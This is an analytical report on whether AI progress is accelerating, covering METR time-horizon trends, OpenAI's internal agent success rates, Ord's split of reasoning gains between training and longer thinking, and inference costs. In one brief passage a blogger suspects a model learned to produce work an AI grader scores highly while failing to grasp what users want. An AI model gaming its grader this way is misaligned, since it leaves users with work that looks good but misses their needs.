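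The difference in growth rates disappeared with the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview. It had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts its 80% horizon at four hours. Both figures are 16 times those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means four doublings in the 15 months to METR's estimate in May 2026, or one every 3.8 months at either level of success.

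The 80% figure is more useful here because four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, notes that Mythos had nearly reached the limit of the task set at 50% success but was still far from it at 80%. He uses this to argue that 50% is a low bar. The room left at 80% also means that a shortage of hard tasks cannot explain the growth there.

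The level of the 80% horizon is much less certain than its growth. METR's figure was 42 minutes for a model that was probably Opus 4.5. Moss calculated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about five for tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. Moss calculated that choosing between Moss's two definitions moves most forecasts by only about a year, because it shifts the whole trend line up or down.

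Other definitions of the horizon can change its measured growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Models and testers both fail more often as tasks get longer, and when their success rates are close across a range of task lengths, a small improvement in the model can lengthen the horizon a lot. The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore evidence of a speed-up only if the same definition gave a longer doubling time in earlier years.

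### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 when they reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. The simpler of their two versions is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is again the probability of success, t is the human time, and α is the model's ability. The new term, f, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, fitted to the data with the sole restriction that difficulty can never fall as tasks get longer. The other version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, using item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams.

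The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two new versions predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement came from models whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes.

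The leading models crossed most of this stretch in 2024. GPT-4 had entered it in 2023, but GPT-4o was still at five minutes in May 2024. By December, o1 had reached about 40 minutes. That is three doublings in seven months, or one every 2.3 months, just as the trend appeared to steepen. If longer tasks in this stretch are only slightly harder, progress in 2024 may have looked faster than it was.

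Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this conclusion. They write that they are not challenging the exponential growth, and their statistical models don't use release dates. Another of their results counts against the conclusion. When they plotted each AI model's estimated ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the points nearly matched METR's original chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match).

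The match is so close because METR estimates each horizon from a model's results on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch has little influence. METR's "five minutes" for GPT-4o is therefore a good measure of how well it did across all the tasks, but an unreliable guide to the length of task it could do half the time. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 reflects better results on many tasks, and it would also appear on a chart of ability. By contrast, a horizon calculated with the spline would jump from two minutes to 30 after a small improvement.

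The stretch also doesn't affect growth since early 2025, because the rise from one hour to 12 took place entirely above it and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat or steep sections beyond 30 hours, which would make future doublings easier or harder than past ones.

### Could the two yardsticks share a flaw?

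The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) appears to confirm the faster trend. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This agreement looks like strong evidence because the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, but it would be much weaker if both measures began rising faster in 2024 for the same artificial reason.

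One plausible explanation is that long tasks magnify small improvements, because a long task is a chain of steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. Long tasks therefore separate weaker models from stronger ones more sharply than short tasks do.

METR's collection combines single-step tasks with longer projects. Even if AI models improved at a steady rate, they could seem to progress slowly while mastering the single-step tasks and quickly once they reached the projects. The trend line would then bend where models moved from one kind of task to the other.

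Something similar may have happened to Epoch AI's measures. Many of the harder benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The mathematics index that Epoch AI used in its test for acceleration relies heavily on these recent benchmarks. WeirdML, the one measure that did not speed up, is a single benchmark, so it never switched from an older test to a newer one. If so, the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon all show a speed-up because they switched to tests that favour reasoning models at about the time those models arrived.

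No one has yet ruled out that the speed-up in the time horizon comes from the way it is measured. METR's formula assumes that every task separates stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply. METR has called letting this vary by task a reasonable change, but had not made it by March 2026. Nguyen and Fithian found a close match between ability and horizon, but this doesn't settle the question because their formula makes the same assumption. The ECI is less exposed to this problem, since Epoch AI estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models. But that adjustment assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape as models improve, and it can't correct for new tests that happen to suit new models.

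However, the seam doesn't explain the timing of the bend in the time horizon well. GPT-4 could already do tasks much longer than a few seconds in March 2023. If the seam had caused the bend, growth should have picked up around then, not 14 months later. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without the single-step tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 changed by no more than 11%, so the fast recent trend doesn't depend on those tasks. The slow trend before 2023 depends on them because the models of that period could do little else.

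If the seam explains part of the speed-up, the earlier pace on METR's chart is wrong, not the recent one. Horizons would have started growing faster once models reached longer tasks, even without a temporary boost. There would then be no reason to expect doubling times to return to seven months unless underlying AI progress slowed.

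## Does the speed-up reach work that cannot be checked automatically?

AI models are getting better at work that no program can score, but they are still worse at it than at work that can be checked automatically. Nobody has measured a doubling time for it. The closest substitute is OpenAI's record of how often its AI agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the 50% horizon implied by those figures doubled every three and a half to five months, about as fast as on METR's tasks. Reliability may be growing much more slowly, as Naam argued that November in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

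### Why automatic scoring matters

RL adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts receive, so every attempt needs a score. If the task is to fix a bug, a program can run the code and return a pass or fail within seconds. People are far slower. If a training run included a million attempts and reviewers paid $50 an hour spent 15 minutes judging each one, the reviewing would take 250,000 hours and cost $12.5 million.

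For some work, nobody can write an automatic test. METR (2025) gives the example of documentation, the text that explains how software works, whose quality a program can't easily judge. Other work gives feedback too slowly. It can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things have affected the result.

A company can use another AI model as the grader, but training then rewards whatever that grader scores highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi suspects something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted.

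METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring too, which makes them more like RL training tasks than most jobs are. If the speed-up since 2024 were confined to such tasks, it would be weak evidence about AI capability in general. It might also fade, because companies would presumably train first on the tasks that are easiest to score, and would then have to pay more for each new batch or find a way to score everything else. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML V2, which recent RL has not targeted, fits this account.

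Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically. A model that has learned to detect its own mistakes while fixing bugs might also detect them while writing a report. Most of the available evidence is about how well models do such work, and much less is about how fast they are improving at it.

### A lower level or slower growth?

Only a widening gap between the horizons on checkable tasks and on ordinary office work would mean that the speed-up had not reached office work. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours on checkable tasks and one hour on office work. If both horizons double every four months, they will be 80 hours and eight hours a year later. The office-work horizon stays about 13 months behind, but it grows just as fast. If it doubles only every seven months, it will reach 3.3 hours, and the gap will have grown from tenfold to 24-fold.

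METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, bad formatting or low overall quality. A scoring program that checked only whether the code worked would have counted these attempts as successes. To learn whether this gap between working and usable code is widening, METR would need to repeat the exercise with newer agents.

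### Are METR's tasks too contrived?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's best-known chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of five ways they differ from real work. A program can score every task. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the AI system changes it.

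Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and rated every task of a minute or longer on them. On the messier half, no model in their study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result, since METR itself considers the messier tasks closer to real work.

However, that 30% also describes performance at a single, earlier point, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. Messier tasks were harder for AI, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This comparison can't settle the question for work without automatic scoring, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

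Witkin's other main criticism is of the human times. METR recruited its testers largely through its staff's professional network, and the times for the 97 software tasks that take a minute or longer come from 286 successful attempts, about three per task. METR also paid the testers by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it offered bonuses for speed. These are good reasons to distrust any particular horizon, but they matter much less for the trend, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times.

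Leaked answers could affect the trend. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks behind those 97 tasks. Eleven of those 35 contain tasks with public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves are public. If newer models have seen more of this material in training, their scores will have risen faster than their ability. METR's check for leaks changed most horizons only slightly, but it dropped only the tasks that METR had published, so it probably missed some whose solutions are available elsewhere.

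### Two tests of judgment

In a November 2026 report on work that is harder to score, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models did worse on two tasks that depend on judgment, which Newsroom America describes.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Even so, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth running. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

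Moving from clearly below the bar to slightly above it within a year is substantial progress, and it counts against the idea that recent gains are limited to checkable tasks. This progress can't be converted into a doubling time, because verbal ratings have no unit. METR would have to find out how long people need to produce designs of each quality. If a design clearly below the bar took an expert four hours and one slightly above it took 32, models would have gained three doublings in a year, or one every four months. If the better design took eight hours, they would have gained only one. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the study, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

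### Naam's figures from inside the companies

Naam challenges the doubling times most directly, arguing that horizons in real work are shorter and grow more slowly. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He estimates from current models' ECI scores that METR's measure would give roughly six and nine hours, or 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

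Google's figure comes from a chart it published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it provides no evidence about growth. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly results for January to July, then extended the series in November with a revised method. The 16 minutes is Naam's own adjustment of OpenAI's data. He raised the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

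OpenAI's success rates and METR's horizons both relate success to human working time, but they differ in almost every other respect:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed collection for all models | Whatever researchers ask for that month |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for a skilled newcomer | Estimated |
| Instructions | Written for a test | Written for a colleague or an agent, and sometimes unclear |
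| Success | Decided mostly by a scoring program | Estimated from real use |

Differences in the speed of the people used for comparison could account for most of the gap. Naam notes that an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers does the work, a task it lists at 16 minutes could take METR's testers more than two and a half hours. A tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. The remaining gap would be two doublings at most, or around seven months of progress at METR's latest pace.

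His comparison also relies on a projection, because nine hours is more than twice the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the longest METR had measured by May.

OpenAI's reports have also varied in what they count as "success". The charts in the September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). The November report's headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

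That difference helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, even though in October its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can handle well-defined tasks under human direction, but much of a researcher's work is neither well defined nor closely directed.

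### How fast is success on real work growing?

OpenAI's November report gives success rates for two lengths of task:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which implies a doubling time shorter than the old doubling time of seven months. This result doesn't depend on fitting a particular curve to the data.

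METR's formula gives a more exact figure. If the tasks are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), two success rates are enough to calculate both numbers in the formula, the 50% horizon and the slope. The slope is 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The table shows the results with those separate slopes and with their average used for both months.

| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
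|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

At 50% success, the horizon for real work at OpenAI has grown about as quickly as the horizon on METR's tasks, whichever slope is right. At 80%, the horizon is far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks in the data, so its estimated growth depends almost entirely on the slope. Separate slopes give a horizon of 16 minutes for October, which happens to equal Naam's adjusted figure, and hardly any growth since March. His claim of slow growth is therefore plausible, and OpenAI's agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR's results for Claude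 Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, but its results for the next record-holder did not.

Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October. Over four months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows 1.5-fold. A fairly small error in the June or October figure would make it hard to tell the two rates apart.

Changes in what researchers ask for could easily cause such an error. Once researchers can trust agents with simple 15-minute jobs, they may give the agents harder jobs that take just as long. Success rates would then rise less than the agents' ability.

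The mix of work can also push the figures up. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October.

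Monitoring has become a larger part of what agents do, according to The Rundown AI. Suppose it grew from 10% to 30% of tasks while agents kept succeeding on 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of all others. The overall success rate would rise from 39% to 48% without any improvement in the agents. That 9-point rise is large, but well short of the 23-point rise OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI could remove the effect of the changing task mix by running its March and October agents on the same sample of past requests and having the researchers who made those requests grade the results.

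## How much of the gain came from letting models think longer?

Most of what the first reasoning models gained on mathematics and science questions came with much longer chains of thought. Estimates of the share range from about half to more than 90%. Much of the disagreement is over how to count a model that has its "thinking" switched off but still writes longer answers than its predecessor. Longer reasoning explains less of the progress since, because later reasoning models have also tended to do better than earlier ones with the same amount of reasoning.

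### Two gains from the same training

A model writes its chain of thought in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. RL can make each token more useful, so that the trained model beats the untrained one even when both write 500 tokens. It can also teach the model to keep making progress over a long chain by checking its results, noticing dead ends and trying other methods. A model without that training might write 15,000 tokens and be no closer to the answer than it was after 1,000.

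Training is a one-time expense, whereas extra thinking tokens add to the cost of every answer. So if most of the gain depends on those tokens, the speed-up that began in 2024 was largely bought with test-time compute.

### Ord's calculation

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford separated the two gains in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He needed scores for a reasoning model and for the model its developer had built it from, but companies rarely identify that earlier model. He chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and assumed Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

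Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits the purpose because users can set how many tokens it may spend on thinking, so a single model supplies scores at several lengths. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens, these scores lie close to a straight line:

score = a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

Here a sets the height of the line and b is the number of percentage points gained each time the tokens increase tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on mathematics questions also rises logarithmically as the model thinks for longer.

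The chart shows the older model as a single point slightly below the newer model's line. The vertical gap between the point and the line is the gain from RL at equal reasoning length. The newer model's further gains along the line come from longer reasoning.

On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions, the line is 6 percentage points above the older model's score at the older model's reasoning length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can make use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and at that length the line is another 28 points higher. Longer reasoning therefore accounts for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%.

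A 30-fold increase in tokens is 10 to the power of 1.48, so the slope b is 28 divided by 1.48, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase and 5.7 points for each doubling. The 6 points from RL at equal length therefore equal the gain from about one doubling of the chain of thought, while the 28 points from longer reasoning take almost five doublings.

Ord repeated the calculation on two other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of an American mathematics competition.

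| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% is probably a little too high. No score can fall below 0%, so the line has to flatten near the bottom, where the older model's score on the mock AIME is. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, which raised the gain at equal length but left it well below the gain from longer reasoning.

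### Why Epoch AI's estimate is lower

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already studied the same two models and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. They measured progress as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one.

To find it, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of one family of models. They then used the curve to find the amount of compute that matched the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the amount the older model had used. For o1 and GPT-4o, the result on GPQA Diamond was about nine. For the two Claude models, the central estimate was around ten.

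Ho and Berg tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. They attributed the improvement with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to test-time compute. Each was about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were tenfold, for example, each half would multiply effective compute by about 3.2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg's "training" half therefore includes some gain from longer outputs, as they acknowledged. Ord compares the models at equal output length and so attributes this gain to longer reasoning.

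By his slopes, using two to three times as many tokens is worth 5.7 to 9 points on MATH level 5. Adding these to the 6 points at equal length gives 12 to 15 points with thinking off, or 34% to 44% of the total gain. The same calculation gives about 27% to 37% on the mock AIME and 56% to 67% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure assumes that the longer reasoning there is ten times the original length. The average across the three benchmarks is 39% to 50%, close to an even split. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well about what happened, and differ mainly in whether they count the extra text the model writes with thinking off as training or as length.

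Ord's way of counting is better for judging cost, since users pay for those tokens whatever the setting is called. But neither estimate applies to AI progress in general, because both rest on the same three benchmarks, which come from fields where reasoning helps a great deal. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on a wider range of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction.

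### Was it the length or the training?

Ord's 82% is the share of the gain on MATH level 5 that would disappear if users held Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older model's length. It is not the share that longer reasoning would have produced without RL. To know that, one would need to let the older model write 30 times as much, and neither Ord nor Epoch AI had a score for that case:

| | Older model's length | 30 times as long |
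|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Starting point | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6 points | +34 points |

Suppose the missing entry, the older model's gain from longer reasoning alone, is 10 points. Adding the length first would then credit longer reasoning with 10 of the 34 points, or 29%, and RL with the other 24. Ord adds the training first, which credits longer reasoning with 28 points, or 82%. The two orders give the same answer only if the older model could have gained the full 28 points from length alone.

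That seems unlikely. Anthropic also compared the same two models on OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer with mouse clicks and key presses. It reported that they scored about the same when limited to a few steps. Both improved with more steps, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved faster, so the gap widened. Anthropic also had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Earlier Sonnet models got stuck near the beginning however many actions they took, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges.

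On such tasks, extra thinking time helps little without the right training, and the benefit of that training hardly shows in a short run. Ord accepts this and describes RL as having unlocked the longer chains of reasoning. His result is best understood as showing that training made the gain possible, but that most of it arrives only when someone also pays for the tokens each time the model runs.

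The gap at equal length also depends on the length chosen. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven token limits between 64 and 4,096. On grade-school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 49%. At 512 tokens the two were nearly level, and at 4,096 GPT-OSS led all four models with 95%. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before giving it. Users who set a tight limit would also be left without an answer in those cases, though.

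### How far to trust the numbers

All of Ord's percentages come from one pair of models made by one company. They also depend on the assumption that the models differ only by RL for reasoning, which is not quite right. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* states that the newer model's training data includes web pages up to November 2024, the month after the older model came out, so Anthropic must have done some other training as well.

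Ord argues that any such improvement would strengthen his conclusion. If the true starting point was 3 points better on MATH level 5 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the RL gain at equal length falls from 6 points to 3, and the share of the gain from longer reasoning rises from 82% to 90%. This holds as long as the other improvements helped equally at every length. If they helped more with long chains, some of the 28 points came from them rather than from longer reasoning alone.

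The straight line doesn't continue indefinitely either. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, raising the token limit in steps of 500 up to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models answered 3% to 19% of questions correctly at one limit but incorrectly at a higher one, depending on the model and benchmark, even after excluding answers that the limit had cut off. Different models usually went wrong on different questions. A more capable model may benefit from far more than 12,000 tokens, but each model has some length beyond which more thinking stops helping.

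Ord's decomposition covers only the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Its most important gap is that it omits the steps from one reasoning model to the next, which account for most of the growth in time horizons since early 2025.

### From one reasoning model to the next

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord roughly compared later models using OpenAI's published charts. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

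These gains are at least comparable in size to the first one. Based on Ord's slopes, the RL gain at equal length in Claude 3.7 Sonnet was equivalent to using about 1.4 times as many tokens on the mock AIME, twice as many on MATH level 5 and four times as many on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI then achieved two successive threefold gains within eight months of o1's release in December 2024.

Data from Epoch AI extends the comparison to the end of 2025. In April of that year, o4-mini on its high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low setting used about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens needed therefore fell almost ninefold, halving about every two and a half months. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because o4-mini is a small model and its tokens are cheap.

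Neither comparison isolates RL, because companies also changed their data, pretraining and model sizes between releases. But both show that reasoning models have kept improving in ways that don't require longer reasoning. If longer reasoning had been the only source of progress, a new model would have needed as many tokens as the old one to reach the same score.

### What larger budgets buy

A more careful test gives several generations of models the same tasks, software and range of token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran such a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), using three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4).

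Each model made ten attempts at every task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, a more generous rule than most users could apply.

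The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget above the level that evaluators usually allow. The budget increases differ widely in size, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
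| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

All of these slopes are shallower than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained about 19 points per tenfold increase on MATH level 5 and about 30 on the mock AIME. The benchmarks in the table are harder, and the table starts from budgets at which the models have already solved much of what they can, so the shallower slopes don't mean that recent models make worse use of tokens. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it is based on 12 problems.

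The SWE-Bench Pro result matters most for time horizons because its tasks are the most like METR's. Nearly doubling an already large token budget added almost nothing. In at least 92% of unsolved attempts, models had begun to submit the same answer repeatedly, and they rarely failed because they had run out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared newer and older models at the same budget. Newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't on all six benchmarks in this part of the study. They were more consistent on five of the benchmarks, and needed fewer tokens for solvable tasks on only four. So at a given budget, progress has consisted mainly of solving harder tasks and failing less often, and less of doing the same work in fewer tokens.

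Newer models are also better at using very large token budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of the later models were still improving as they approached 10 million tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular also found that extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones on cybersecurity tasks. Both of the gains that RL brought to Claude 3.7 Sonnet have therefore continued in later models.

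Repeated attempts at the same task don't explain the progress. A developer can spend a large budget on one long attempt, or divide it among ten shorter ones and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Dividing the budget raised the average score on all five main benchmarks, but the benefit tended to shrink with each generation of models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with a single long attempt.

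Whether extra time helps depends heavily on the model. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked ten models on research and engineering tasks that ran for up to 12 hours. Average scores rose in every interval, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from an average of 83% early on to 48% in the last interval. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, but the gap between them widened over time.

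### Time horizons with and without the extra tokens

Estimates of how much reasoning contributes to exam scores can't be applied directly to METR's trend, because percentage points on an exam don't convert into doublings of the time horizon. Two other pieces of evidence are more directly relevant to the trend.

One is a June 2026 study of time horizons for models that answer without a chain of thought. These horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agents, so they doubled about half as often. Taken at face value, this means about half of the agents' doublings would have happened without written reasoning, because models could work out more before writing anything.

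Longer reasoning explains only part of the other half. METR's agents can also run programs, read the results and correct their mistakes, and they have become better at that. Models already wrote out their steps before 2024, though more briefly, so removing the whole chain of thought takes away more than what reasoning models added.

The comparison is weaker still because the two doubling times come from different tasks. A model that can't write anything down before it answers can only attempt questions with short answers, whereas METR's longer tasks involve writing and testing software. Doubling the time a human needs may add much more difficulty to one kind of task than to the other. Even within METR's collection, tasks that take humans three minutes and 25 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A doubling every 373 days on short questions could therefore represent faster or slower improvement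 than the same doubling time on software projects.

The other piece of evidence avoids this problem by changing only the token limit on the same tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) calculated 80% time horizons on a set of short cybersecurity exercises. AISI had earlier found that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the new analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

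If growth at the higher token limit is 1.6 times growth at the lower one, about five-eighths of it also appears at the lower limit, and the other three-eighths appears only when models can use more tokens. If the 4.7-month figure also holds for the past year, the doubling time at 50 million tokens would be about 2.9 months. Most of the recent progress on these exercises therefore didn't depend on the larger budget, but the larger budget made progress look much faster.

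Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the leading models' horizon, from roughly two hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace measured under the lower limit. An evaluator who raised the limit gradually over the years would measure this gain together with the improvement in the models.

The five-eighths may overstate what models gained without longer reasoning, because a model can use fewer tokens than its limit allows. If older models stopped after 500,000 tokens and newer ones continued to 2.5 million, some of the growth at the lower limit also came from longer runs. AISI could check this by comparing how many tokens each generation used.

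Longer tasks inevitably require some increase in tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity exercises. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly (human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0), so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. METR's longest horizon grew 12-fold between February 2025 and February 2026. If AISI's relationship holds, work of that length would need about six to 12 times as many tokens even if models reasoned no more about each step.

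## Is an hour of AI work getting more expensive?

On software tasks like METR's, an hour of AI work had probably not become more expensive by early 2026. Leading models cost far more per task than their predecessors, but mainly because the tasks were longer. On exam questions, which stay the same length from year to year, the cost of a record score has risen steeply. Price data for the newest models are too incomplete to show whether either pattern has continued.

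### Two growth rates

AI systems are taking on longer tasks, so a rising cost per task is not a warning sign in itself. It would be more worrying if the cost were also rising for each hour of work the tasks would take a human.

If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also grows eightfold, the hourly cost stays the same. If the task cost doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year and the hourly cost doubles. At that rate, an hourly cost of $4 would take about five years to reach $120, roughly a programmer's rate. If task costs doubled every two months, it would take about 20 months.

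### Ord's cost curves

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out which of these was happening. He first asked METR what it had spent on each model. METR replied that the totals would be misleading, because it aims for each model's best performance and deliberately keeps spending after progress has stopped. It had spent barely enough on some models to reach their plateau, and many times more than needed on others.

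Ord therefore worked from a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results. It plots each model's time horizon against its budget per task, with both axes logarithmic. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, since doubling both the cost and the task length leaves the hourly cost unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs.

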